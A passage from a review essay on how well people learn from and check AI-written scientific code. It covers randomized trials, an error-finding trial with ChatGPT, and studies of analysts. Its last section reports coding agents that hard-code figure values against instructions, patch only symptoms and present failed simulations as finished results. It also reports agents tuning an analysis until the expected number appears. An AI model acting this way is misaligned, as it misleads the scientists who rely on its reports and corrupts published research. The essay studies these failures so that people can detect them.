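The trial also lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterwards. They earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to study Trio than someone who needed it for a job. One AI user wrote that they had wanted to understand the library much better but knew there wouldn't be time. Anthropic agrees that the trial doesn't show whether an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill.

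Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to harm learning more than chat does, because agents require less participation. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 54 computer science students, who built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

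The agent users finished faster and their games met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code (*d* above 0.80). They could see every change the agent proposed and a summary of its work. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, and the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. Even the more careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. These subgroups were small, and their members again chose how to work.

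Everyone then had to add features to the game with only the restricted chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. They did worse than others whose first versions were equally good, but this comparison statistically adjusts for the quality of the first version, which the agent had itself affected. Someone can therefore extend a good program without understanding it well, but a scientist who has to judge whether the program is good needs that understanding more.

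### Trials that found no harm, or a benefit

Other trials of people learning to program had less worrying results. At the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and colleagues randomly assigned 452 students in an introductory course to do a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave hints, or without AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, both AI groups did better on the exercise, but a supervised test without AI showed no measurable difference in learning between either of them and the group that had worked without it. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* warns that unrestricted AI may undermine the struggle that deeper learning requires. The test results don't show this harm, although the analysis included only 275 of the students.

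Contractor and Reyes also summarize a 2023 trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues with 69 novices aged 10 to 17. AI greatly improved their work during the lessons but made no detectable difference on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, those who had used AI did somewhat better at modifying code, though the evidence was marginal. In two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, German university students who had practised Python with ChatGPT scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The team's earlier report, *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024), found that asking for explanations improved learning and asking for solutions reduced it.

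*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) reports an early 2026 trial in which novices' programs scored 92% on average when written with unrestricted AI and 65% when written by hand. *Knowledge Markers* (2026), apparently describing the same trial, reports that 18 of the 26 people who had worked by hand succeeded at a later task without AI, compared with 6 of the 26 who had used unrestricted AI. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

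*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students published from 2023 to 2025. On average, AI raised exam scores by 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The gain was 0.76 when students could use AI in the exam itself, but the estimate was −0.06 when they couldn't, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24, so the effect could be a modest harm or a modest benefit. Six of the ten studies did not assign students at random.

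AI can also help people learn when they have a fixed amount of time and a reason to learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Payment depended partly on their test scores. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test taken without it. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Most of those who used AI asked it mainly to explain things, and only 9% used it purely to do the work for them.

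This trial tested reading and writing, so it provides little evidence about debugging. But it suggests that the harm Shen and Tamkin found depends on the circumstances, perhaps including their instruction to work quickly. Trials may also disagree partly because they differed in how well they kept the control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, which can hide a real difference between groups.

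### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Shen and Tamkin's trial shows that people with the assistant learned less of a new skill. It doesn't show the "erosion" of skills that they write of, because none of the participants had any experience with Trio beforehand. To show that AI makes people lose a skill, researchers would have to test people who already have it, let some of them rely on AI for months, and then test everyone again without AI.

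Losing coding skills could affect verification differently from never learning them. An experienced scientist who is out of practice may still remember that a smoothing window has units and know to check them. A beginner who never learned this may not think to check. Refresher practice could help the scientist, but the beginner needs to learn what can go wrong. This is an inference, as none of these trials compared the two.

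*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) might seem to be evidence of lost skill. In three randomized experiments, adults recruited online solved a series of problems, some with help from GPT-5. Those who had the AI then lost access to it without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

| Problems | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
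|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment avoided this by testing participants before the AI became available. AI users still solved significantly fewer problems afterwards, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

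Adults are unlikely to forget fractions after fifteen minutes with a chatbot. The people without AI had just practised on similar problems, and those whose AI was taken away may have been less willing to make an effort, especially since nobody paid them for correct answers. Liu and colleagues think AI may change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels harder. They didn't test whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence of lasting loss of skill, but something other than AI might explain a change in that study.

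If the drop in persistence extends to programming, scientists checking code could give up before they find an error, because tracing a strange number to its cause can take hours. The experiments didn't involve code, though, and a scientist with a paper at stake has more reason to continue than someone answering fraction problems for a small fee.

### A doctoral student who learns through an assistant

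None of these trials followed doctoral students as they learned data analysis, so applying the results to them requires inference. Whether the results apply to them matters because doctoral students and postdocs use coding agents more often than tenured professors do.

Suppose an ecology student fertilizes 20 plots of land, leaves another 20 alone, and measures plant growth ten times in each plot. The student has never analysed repeated measurements and asks an agent to test whether fertilizer increases growth. The agent writes a script that treats the data as 400 independent measurements. The script runs and reports a small p-value.

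But ten measurements from one plot tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than measurements from ten different plots. If any two measurements from the same plot have a correlation of 0.5, the script's standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 2.3. An effect that the script reports as three standard errors from zero is actually about 1.3 away, which is weak evidence that fertilizer works. Students who have worked through this kind of data themselves may be more likely to know to ask how the script handles plots than those who have only delegated such analyses.

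Shen and Tamkin's results make this outcome plausible, particularly if the student is rushing to meet a deadline and asks only for code. They also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues that is closer to the student's situation than learning Trio is. In that study, AI enabled consultants without technical training to do data science tasks, but the improvement didn't last once they lost access to the AI.

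There are also reasons to expect a better outcome for the student. A doctorate lasts years, so the student has many chances to meet the same idea again, and a supervisor may ask about the plots. The student can also ask the agent why it chose this test and what the test assumes. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction led students in an introductory programming course to write prompts better suited to learning, so such habits can at least be taught.

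The student may also sense that they are learning less. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people without AI reported learning more, and they scored higher on the quiz. Balepur and colleagues' agent users knew they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. Knowing about the gap in their understanding may not be enough to make a student spend an afternoon closing it.

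## A randomized trial of researchers looking for errors in analysis code

In 2024 the Institute for Replication, which brings researchers together to re-run published studies, held a trial in which researchers searched for mistakes in the code behind real articles, with or without AI. This task was much closer to checking a paper than those in the learning trials, which tested people on short programs.

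### Seven hours and three tasks

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven one-day events with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. The organizers randomly formed 103 teams of about three people and gave each team an article from a leading economics, political science or psychology journal, along with its data and code. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen numbers by running the original code, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks.

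A second random draw split the teams into three groups. Thirty-three teams used no AI, 35 could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, and 35 had to do everything through ChatGPT. Teams in the last group could not read the article, the data or the code themselves, but they could run code that ChatGPT gave them on their own computers. The organizers trusted these teams to follow the rules.

The organizers chose 12 articles in which the Institute had found coding errors but had not yet made them public. They could therefore compare each team's report with a list of known errors, and ChatGPT could not have gotten the answers from the internet.

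### What counted as a major error

Brodeur and colleagues called an error major if it could, in theory, affect the claim the team was testing. So a mistake in the outcome variable is major even if correcting it would barely change the result. Minor errors included missing software packages and wrong file paths, which are easy to fix and don't threaten the conclusion.

An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), gives examples in its appendix. One article asked whether arrests and convictions deter terrorism in Europe. Its outcome was supposed to be the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of attacks per person, a transformation that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros:

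asinh(*x*) = ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1))

For a country with no attacks, this is ln 1 = 0, but in the article's data such countries had values above zero. The article's data also listed zero attacks for some countries in years when the terrorism database didn't cover them because they had not yet joined the European Union.

Another article, on housing discrimination, used a variable for whether a person was "of color". The code set this variable to zero for people listed as "other" as well as for those listed as white. It also treated different spellings of a city's name as different cities, which undermines an adjustment meant to compare people within the same city.

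All of these are silent errors. Someone who knows the formula can find the impossible values by looking at a country with no attacks. To find the false zeros, a checker has to know which years the database covers, and the code may look entirely correct.

### Fewer major errors with ChatGPT

These are the results for the three groups. The times are averages for teams that succeeded in reproducing the numbers.

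| | No AI | ChatGPT allowed | Only through ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams that worked only through ChatGPT did much worse at reproducing the numbers than either of the other groups (*p* < 0.001 for each comparison). The difference between the other two groups, 94% and 91%, could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.70).

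Teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. The difference in unadjusted averages was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). After adjustment for team size, seniority, the event and the statistical software, the difference was 1.02 errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74, *p* = 0.006). The ChatGPT teams found more minor errors, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.44), and neither were the other differences in minor errors.

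The gap in major errors warrants caution. The number found varied widely among teams without AI, so a few very successful teams could have raised their average. The gap also came mainly from teams that used the statistical program Stata, and in the 2025 version it appeared only among them. That version also has different error counts. In it, teams without AI found an average of 1.36 major and 1.42 minor errors, compared with 0.63 and 0.94 for teams that could use ChatGPT. In the other version, teams without AI also found more major errors, but they found fewer minor ones.

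Brodeur and colleagues also calculated that teams missed about 85% of the known errors on average. Given the differences between the groups, this implies that even teams without AI missed roughly 78%. Teams that could use ChatGPT missed about 4 percentage points more than teams without AI, which was not a significant difference. Teams that worked only through ChatGPT missed 15 points more, which was significant. On this measure, there is little sign that having ChatGPT available made people worse at finding errors.

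Teams also reported an average of 0.68 errors that were not real, with no significant difference between the groups. This is a substantial number of false alarms, since teams found an average of 0.87 real major errors.

It is unclear why ChatGPT might have reduced the number of major errors that people found. An obvious possible explanation is overreliance. A team that asks ChatGPT what the code does may read less of the code, and a summary can easily leave out how the code handles people listed as "other". The 2025 version supported this idea by reporting that, among teams allowed to use ChatGPT, those that sent it fewer messages found more errors. In the 2026 version, the teams that sent fewer messages found fewer errors. None of the 2026 differences was significant, so the trial provides no clear evidence for or against overreliance.

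### Faster according to the people who used it

In April 2025, Brodeur and colleagues held focus groups with 25 participants. Those who had been allowed to use ChatGPT said it had sped things up, but the measured times don't show this. On average, their teams took 11 minutes longer than teams without it to reproduce the numbers (*p* = 0.51) and 20 minutes longer to find a first major error (*p* = 0.49). Neither difference is significant, and both comparisons leave out teams that never succeeded, so ChatGPT may have sped teams up or slowed them down a little.

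The mismatch resembles the one in METR's trial of software developers, but the evidence is weaker. Only 11 people from these teams joined the focus groups, and they were recalling events from months earlier. They had mostly used ChatGPT for small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and it may well have sped those up without shortening the whole task.

People who worked only through ChatGPT said it slowed them down, and the measured times are consistent with this. They described made-up reasoning from ChatGPT, long rounds of debugging, and growing fatigue from writing prompt after prompt.

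### How far the results carry over

The trial tested whether ChatGPT helps people check human-written code from 12 analyses in peer-reviewed articles. It didn't test whether people can check code written by AI, which may contain different mistakes. AI-written code may also be tidier and better commented, which could make it easier to read or make its mistakes look more plausible.

The teams were also new to the articles and their data, which probably made errors harder to notice. But they knew they were looking for errors and had most of a day to do it, whereas a scientist with a finished script and a believable result may never look. Participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did, so some may not have tried very hard.

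The AI models were mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was available at the last few events but couldn't read uploaded files. ChatGPT could run Python, but the articles' code was in R or Stata, so a team working only through ChatGPT often had to copy code and error messages back and forth. A coding agent of late 2026 can run R and Stata code directly if the software is installed. The 37% success rate is therefore a poor measure of what AI can do now, and Brodeur and colleagues described it as a lower bound.

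### A wrong number can be perfectly reproducible

Every article in the trial had known coding errors, yet 31 of the 33 teams without AI reproduced the published numbers. Computational reproducibility only requires getting the same numbers from the same data and code, and code that puts people in the wrong group will do so every time it runs.

*Can AI do replications?* (2026), a test of AI models on a published economics paper, describes an error of this kind. The economics paper's code looked up values from earlier and later periods by counting rows in the data. If a city has rows for 2001, 2002 and 2004, code that treats the row before 2004 as "last year" uses the value from 2002, two years earlier. Anyone who runs the code will get the published figure, because the code repeats the same miscount.

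Reproduction is still worth attempting because it can reveal that an author copied a number wrongly, used a different version of the data or left out part of the code. But it can't show that the code does what the article describes. In a separate project, Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues reproduced more than 85% of the published claims in 110 recent articles (*Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, 2026). When they repeated the analyses with different reasonable choices, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant. The other 28% need not involve coding errors, but reproducing the original numbers would not have revealed that their significance depended on those choices.

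### Coding agents have mostly solved the easier task

Newer AI systems are much better at reproduction. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an AI workflow that collects an article's files, sets up the software, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. It fully reproduced 237 (94%) of 251 political science articles with accessible data and code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to the AI company K-Dense, Claude Code reproduced 78% of the study's 221 tasks from 54 articles. These rates are not directly comparable with the 37% from 2024 because the articles and rules differed.

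The study of Claude Code and Codex also tried prompts that put matching the published results ahead of running the supplied code faithfully. This is dangerous when an agent knows the number it is supposed to find, because it may adjust the analysis until that number appears. Doing so reproduces nothing, but the agent's report may look the same as one from a faithful run.

An agent can reveal more by writing the analysis again than by running the old code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents do this for 48 social science papers that people had already confirmed to be reproducible. For the three best agents, the new estimate had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. A mismatch might come from an error in the published code, an error in the agent's code, or a vague description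 in the paper.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two agents tried to reproduce one published study with five different amounts of information. They could reach the study's main conclusions from a description of its methods, but they could reliably match its exact numbers only when they had the original code. A small numerical disagreement between two programs is therefore weak evidence of a mistake in either one.

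None of these four studies measured whether researchers who work with a coding agent find more errors than researchers who work alone. Teams using ChatGPT found few major errors. That result may be out of date, but better reproduction rates don't show that such teams now find more.

### When the wrong answer is the expected one

People may start looking for coding errors only when a result looks strange. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, with an experiment in a World Bank recruitment process. The participants were 1,036 applicants for research assistant jobs and a research fellowship, and about 94% had a master's degree or were studying for one. Nobody told them to look for an error, but they had good reason to get the answers right.

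The applicants first read about six trials of programs that match teaching to what pupils already know. In all six trials, the programs raised test scores, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. More than 87% of the applicants guessed that another such program would have an effect in that range. The applicants then received invented data from 480 schools in two states and had to estimate the program's effect in one state, then the other.

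The trap was that the data recorded missing test results as 99. The accompanying data dictionary explained this, but an applicant who overlooked the explanation would treat those pupils as having scored 99. Suppose that real scores average 50 in both groups, but 6% are missing in the schools with the program and 3% in the others. The averages become 0.94 × 50 + 0.06 × 99 = 52.9 and 0.97 × 50 + 0.03 × 99 = 51.5, so a program with no effect appears to raise scores by about 1.5 points.

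The program in the experiment had almost no effect in either state. With the 99s left in, it appeared to raise scores by 0.15 standard deviations in one state and lower them by 0.16 in the other. The order of the states was random, so some applicants who made this mistake saw the result they expected on the first question, while others saw a surprising one.

The main analysis covered 788 applicants who had shown that they could run a regression. When the error gave the expected result first, only 7.8% noticed it on that question. The share was about one percentage point higher when the error gave a surprising result first, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.61). Ferman and Finamor had planned this comparison in advance.

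They later realized that answers to the second question were also informative. Some people notice a problem only because their two answers conflict, and this can happen in either order. Of the applicants who had already seen the surprising result, 0.5% first noticed the error on the second question, compared with about 2% of those who saw the surprising result only then. The 1.5-percentage-point difference is another estimate of how many people catch the error only when its result is surprising. Combining both estimates gives 1.4 points, or 18% of the original 7.8%. This is the basis for the paper's statement that people were almost 20% more likely to detect the error when its result was surprising.

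The evidence for this increase is suggestive. The combined estimate has a *p*-value of 0.051, or 0.028 in the plan's one-sided test of whether surprise helps. The estimate also relies on a comparison that was not in the plan. With all applicants included, it falls to about one point (*p* = 0.12). Applicants with stronger coding skills noticed the 99s more often but showed no sign of depending less on surprise.

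More than nine in ten applicants missed the error on the first question, whichever result they saw, even though the data dictionary described the code for missing scores. This finding is much clearer than the effect of surprise.

Uneven checking can turn random mistakes into a bias, even if nobody cheats. If half of 1,000 coding errors push results towards what the scientist expects and half push them away, about 461 of the first kind and 454 of the second would go undetected at the detection rates in this experiment. The numbers are close because people miss over 90% of both kinds. But if scientists caught only 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second, they would miss 400 errors that support the hypothesis and 100 that don't. If each error shifts an estimate by 0.1, the undetected errors would shift it by an average of 0.06 in the expected direction.

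Ferman and Finamor point out that researchers sometimes expect to find no effect. In a placebo test, a researcher looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, such as an effect of a law in the years before it passed. If a coding error hides a real difference, the test seems to succeed and the researcher has little reason to look further.

The habit matters for AI-written code because many scientists judge such code by its output, though the experiment didn't compare people with and without AI. A scientist who gets a surprising result can also ask a coding agent to look for a bug and get an answer within minutes. If scientists ask only when they dislike the result, agents could help them remove the errors that contradict their hypothesis and leave the ones that support it.

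## Whether results from software developers carry over to researchers

The participants in most trials that carefully measured speed or security were software developers and computer science students. O'Brien quotes the researcher Diane Kelly, who called the gap between scientific programmers and software engineers a "chasm". Some differences should make it harder for scientists to catch mistakes in AI-written code, and others should make it easier. The table shows whether each difference probably helps or hinders scientists, compared with a typical developer in these trials. These are inferences, since none of the trials isolated these effects.

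| How researchers tend to differ | Chance of catching an error | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less formal training in programming | Lower | Greater |
| Know the language less well but the data better | Lower for faults in the code, higher for odd results | Greater |
| Fewer automatic tests and reviewers | Lower | Greater, partly because nobody reviews the code |
| Vaguer requests | Lower | Smaller |
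| Correct output unknown | Lower, unless the result is impossible | Little effect |
| Shorter scripts | Higher | Greater |
| Scripts with a shorter life | Lower | Little effect |
| Careers that depend on publishing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Newer AI tools than in most trials | Unclear | Greater |

### Training and familiarity

Scientists who program are often self-taught, but many have years of practice. O'Brien surveyed 199 University of Michigan researchers who had tried programming with AI. The median respondent had programmed for six years, and 53% worked mainly in two or more programming languages. The researchers O'Brien interviewed often knew one of their languages only superficially.

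An assistant probably helps someone who doesn't know a programming language well more than it helped METR's developers, who knew their projects very well. But that person is also less likely to notice when the assistant has chosen the wrong function.

Inexperienced programmers may also skip the check. O'Brien describes a study of GitHub Copilot with 24 fairly inexperienced participants, half of whom had trouble understanding the code it produced. The experimenters saw participants accept code without trying to check it eight times, yet 19 of the 24 said they would rather work with Copilot.

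Training alone doesn't ensure that people catch mistakes in code. In the security experiment by Perry and colleagues, even people with decades of experience submitted insecure code. Knowing what can go wrong in a specific kind of program may matter more than general skill. If the program analyzes data on nerve cells or household incomes, a scientist may know more about what can go wrong than a professional developer.

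### Reviewers, short scripts and the pressure to publish

Another developer usually reviewed the code in METR's trial, but only ten of the 506 researchers who described how they had checked AI-written code mentioned a colleague or supervisor. O'Brien and colleagues say these few seem to have asked whoever was nearby rather than followed a regular review process. One respondent usually read the code only after seeing that it worked, and admitted, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

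The lack of reviewers also makes AI look faster. METR's measured times included time spent on changes reviewers asked for. A scientist without a reviewer doesn't spend that time, so part of the apparent saving comes from skipping review.

Scientists who write short scripts have an advantage over the developers METR studied, because a person can read all of a 50-line script and it has few of the unwritten conventions that caused problems for AI in those developers' million-line projects. Scientists who work on large simulations don't have this advantage.

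Errors are harder to catch in code that is used only briefly, though. If thousands of people use a program, some of them will report its faults. A researcher may run an analysis script for the last time in the week the paper goes to a journal, and after that there are few chances to find any mistakes left in it.

The pressure to publish could make scientists check code more or less carefully. Coding errors have led to retractions, which gives scientists a reason to check. But they get credit for publishing a paper and none for checking code that turns out to be right, and if they find a mistake, they may lose the result. Developers have deadlines too, but those who maintain a project have to deal with its faults later. None of the studies measured whether researchers under more pressure check AI-written code less.

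### Vague requests and unknown answers

Participants in the developer trials usually had a definite task, such as fixing a bug or signing a message. Scientists often work out what an analysis should do while they are doing it, so the assistant has to guess more. But scientists have an advantage in checking the code, because the person reading it is usually the one who asked for it and so knows what the request meant.

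Scientists also know some properties of the correct answer even when they don't know its exact value. One of the 506 researchers looked for asymmetry in a matrix that should have been symmetric. A neuroscientist would see at once that a cell whose pulses last a millisecond can't fire 4,000 times a second, but a developer might not.

Checking whether a result is believable protects only against large errors. Suppose any rate from 1 to 50 pulses a second is believable and the true rate is 9. A mistake that doubles or even quintuples the rate still gives a believable number.

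Scientists may also feel surest when a result is easy to look at. O'Brien and colleagues measured people's confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output on a five-point scale. After adjusting for programming experience, confidence was 0.24 points higher among people who described making a plot than among the rest, and 0.30 points lower among those who described fixing a bug. Several people treated a plot as proof of its own correctness, and one wrote, "I probably accept it immediately".

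### Analysts who knew the AI might be wrong

Professional data analysts fall between developers and scientists. They want an answer more than a program, and many have little training in software. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company. Only nine said they were very comfortable with programming.

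In sessions of about an hour, the participants checked analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran Python code. For each analysis, they had a dataset, the request the AI had received, and a fuller description of what the analysis was meant to find out. They could read the code and the AI's explanation, and sort and filter a table of the data after each major step, but they couldn't ask the AI questions.

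Eight of the ten analyses were wrong, even though the code ran. The AI missed products listed under "Nivea Men" when it was asked for the top-rated Nivea products. When asked how many items bought in November had been returned, it counted units instead of distinct products.

Gu and colleagues don't report what share of the errors participants caught, but their records allow a rough estimate of the minimum they missed. Participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses. They noticed a possible problem in 34 checks, at least four of which were on correct analyses. So in at least 9 of the 39 checks on faulty analyses (23%), the participant apparently noticed nothing wrong. The true share of missed errors may be higher, because someone who noticed a problem could still reach the wrong conclusion. All the participants knew that the AI might be wrong and had practised on an example with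 an error.

One faulty analysis was supposed to count the flights arriving in a city but counted bookings instead. To a participant who had never used Python, 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot", so they looked more closely at the AI's steps. A software engineer with 15 years of experience was doubtful at first, but compared the code and the explanation with the data and decided that the result "looked more or less correct". These are only two people, but they show how a sense of how large a number should be can reveal a mistake that someone reading the code misses.

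Another participant used the AI's code and explanation to work out what the result should be, then accepted the analysis because the result matched. The expected result was based on the AI's mistake, so the comparison couldn't reveal it.

Some participants who didn't know Python got around this by translating each step into a language they knew, such as SQL, which people use to query databases. Participants also tended to notice errors sooner when the AI had stated its assumptions. In one analysis of hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it assumed a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, and two participants realized this was wrong.

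Scientists usually know their own data better than these participants knew theirs, which should help them check the code. But they rarely have a written description of the goal, a table for every step, or a warning that the code may be wrong.

Code Interpreter was also much weaker than the agents of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find if the code always runs and looks tidy. Gu and colleagues expect misreadings of short requests to persist regardless of the model. A newer assistant could reduce them by asking what the user meant, but only if it detects that the request is unclear.

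### Two views of the quick glance

A study of an experimental spreadsheet gives a less favourable picture of quick checks. The spreadsheet, described in *GridBook* by Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues, turns a calculation typed as an ordinary sentence into a formula. Twenty data analysts new to the system tried it in two laboratory studies. They could see both the formula and the result, but they relied heavily on looking at the result and seldom read the formula closely or tested it.

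According to O'Brien, people who checked this way tended to be overconfident in incorrect results. One of them accepted a table of wrong summary statistics because it had the right shape. This single observed case shows that the mistake happens, but not how often.

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, considered quick checks effective and advised analysts to use several kinds. The disagreement arises partly because "quick check" can mean different things. Theirs included adding up rows, comparing a few results with the original data and asking whether a number fits common knowledge. Unlike a glance at the shape of a table, these checks test the numbers themselves.

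The difference is clear in one of their tasks, where the AI had to make a table of shows with genres in the rows and languages in the columns. The percentages should have added up to 100 for each language, but the AI made them add up to 100 for each genre. If there were 30 English and 10 Hindi dramas, and 30 English and 30 Hindi comedies, the English column should show 50% for dramas and 50% for comedies, but the AI's version would show 75% and 50%.

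The faulty table has the right shape and believable percentages. Adding up the English column gives 125% and exposes the mistake in seconds. Adding up a row gives 100% and seems to confirm the table, so even this check requires knowing whether the rows or the columns should total 100%.

The participants also had different tasks. Gu and colleagues asked people to judge someone else's analysis and gave them the data from each step. The spreadsheet users were trying to finish their own analysis, and checking was only part of the work. Most scientists who use an assistant are in the same position as the spreadsheet users.

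Neither study measured how often a quick check catches an error. Gu and colleagues also called a check effective when it gave people confidence in a result, but the software engineer who approved the flight count was confident too. The two views are compatible if a glance catches gross errors and comparing the result with an independent expectation catches some of the subtler ones.

### Which findings probably hold for researchers

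Misplaced confidence very probably carries over to researchers, because studies of researchers have found signs of it. The scientists O'Brien interviewed were mostly confident, but three of them had missed errors. Among the 506 researchers, confidence was only weakly related to checking. Teams in the trial by Brodeur and colleagues also missed most of the known errors, although humans had written the code and the trial didn't measure confidence.

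The size of the problem is unknown. Perry and colleagues graded the security of participants' code and compared the grades with the participants' confidence, but none of these studies did the same for scientific code. The newer security experiments also cast doubt on whether AI causes the problem.

METR's finding that AI slowed people down probably doesn't hold for researchers who write short scripts with current tools. Its finding that people misjudge how much time AI saves is more likely than not to hold, because researchers also can't see how long the job would have taken without AI. There is little direct evidence for this, and it comes from small focus groups in Brodeur and colleagues' trial.

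Such judgements are difficult, perhaps because the time a tool saves depends on what the person would have used instead, and a scientist may not have a clear alternative in mind. In the spreadsheet experiments, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues found that analysts worked significantly faster with typed sentences than with computational notebooks, which mix code and results in one document, but not significantly faster than with an ordinary spreadsheet.

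Weaker learning is the least certain of the three. It probably holds for researchers who hurriedly hand unfamiliar work to an AI assistant, as some participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial did, but other trials found no harm to learning or even a benefit.

Several of the 506 researchers told O'Brien and colleagues that they try to protect themselves by never pasting in the AI's code, and instead retype or adapt it. Retyping probably helps little, judging by the quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Adapting the code to their own data takes more thought and may teach them more.

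## AI coding agents that make failing research code appear to succeed

Scientists need to check code more carefully the more often it is wrong and the harder its failures are to see. Coding agents still often get scientific code wrong. When Xu and colleagues had agents repair scientific programs for SWE-bench Science, Claude Opus 5 passed every hidden test on 47.9% of the 119 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 42.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 40.3%.

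The agents also had some visible tests to help them, and Opus 5 averaged 96.6% on those. A scientist who saw only those test results would have had little sign that more than half of the repairs were faulty or incomplete.

Xu and colleagues also sorted 639 failures from eight agents into four kinds. The examples in this table are invented and concern a script that counts the pulses of nerve cells.

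| Kind of failure | Invented example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair | The agent corrects the units of the smoothing window in one file, but another file still uses the old units | 33% |
| Wrong scientific idea | The agent counts every crossing of the threshold as a pulse, whether the signal is rising or falling | 28% |
| Repair that doesn't generalize | The script now works at 20,000 measurements a second but not at other recording speeds | 24% |
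| Repair of the symptom only | The rates are too high, so the agent raises the threshold until the example recording gives the expected count | 15% |

Giving agents extra scientific background didn't reliably help. On 91 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 29 times with the background and 33 times without it. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-flash succeeded 21 times with it and 15 times without it. Either difference could be due to chance.

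In failures like these, the agent delivers a real program that does the wrong thing. Sometimes an agent instead presents output as the result of a computation that failed or never ran, which is called fabricated success.

### From a failed simulation to a finished figure

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from 30 published physics papers. Each agent received a paper, wrote the simulation from scratch and had to save its results in files of a set format. No agent fully reproduced any paper. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the methods but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. The other models were Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Minimax 2.7 and GLM-5.

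In several tasks, the agent went through the same three steps:

1. It wrote plausible simulation code, which crashed, ran too slowly or failed to settle on an answer.
2. Instead of finding the cause, it filled the output files with typed-in values, a simplified formula or a curve fitted by hand.
3. It delivered files in the right format, which made the substitution hard to detect from the files alone.

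One of these tasks used the density-matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating the state of a chain of quantum particles. The method first builds up the chain, then sweeps back and forth along it to refine the answer. The agent's program appeared to contain both stages, but the sweeping stage only repeated the build-up. The scripts that made the figures didn't use the simulation's results. They calculated their points from exponential decay formulas with constants the agent had typed in, although the instructions explicitly forbade hard-coded output. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

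Agents also produced many wrong results without fabricating anything. In a task about laser pulses, the code left out a step that reorders the data before a Fourier transform. This moved the pulse from time zero to −500 femtoseconds, so the part of the output that should have contained it was almost empty, yet the program finished normally. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced such an anomaly to its cause and rarely tested their code on a simple case with a known answer.

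### A fallback that invents the data

Fabricated success can take very little code. Suppose a laboratory has saved the firing rates of 40 untreated and 40 treated cells in a file. One entry is the text "NA" because an electrode came loose. The loading function expects numbers, so it stops with an error. An agent told to get the script working might write this:

```python
import numpy as np

def load_rates(path):
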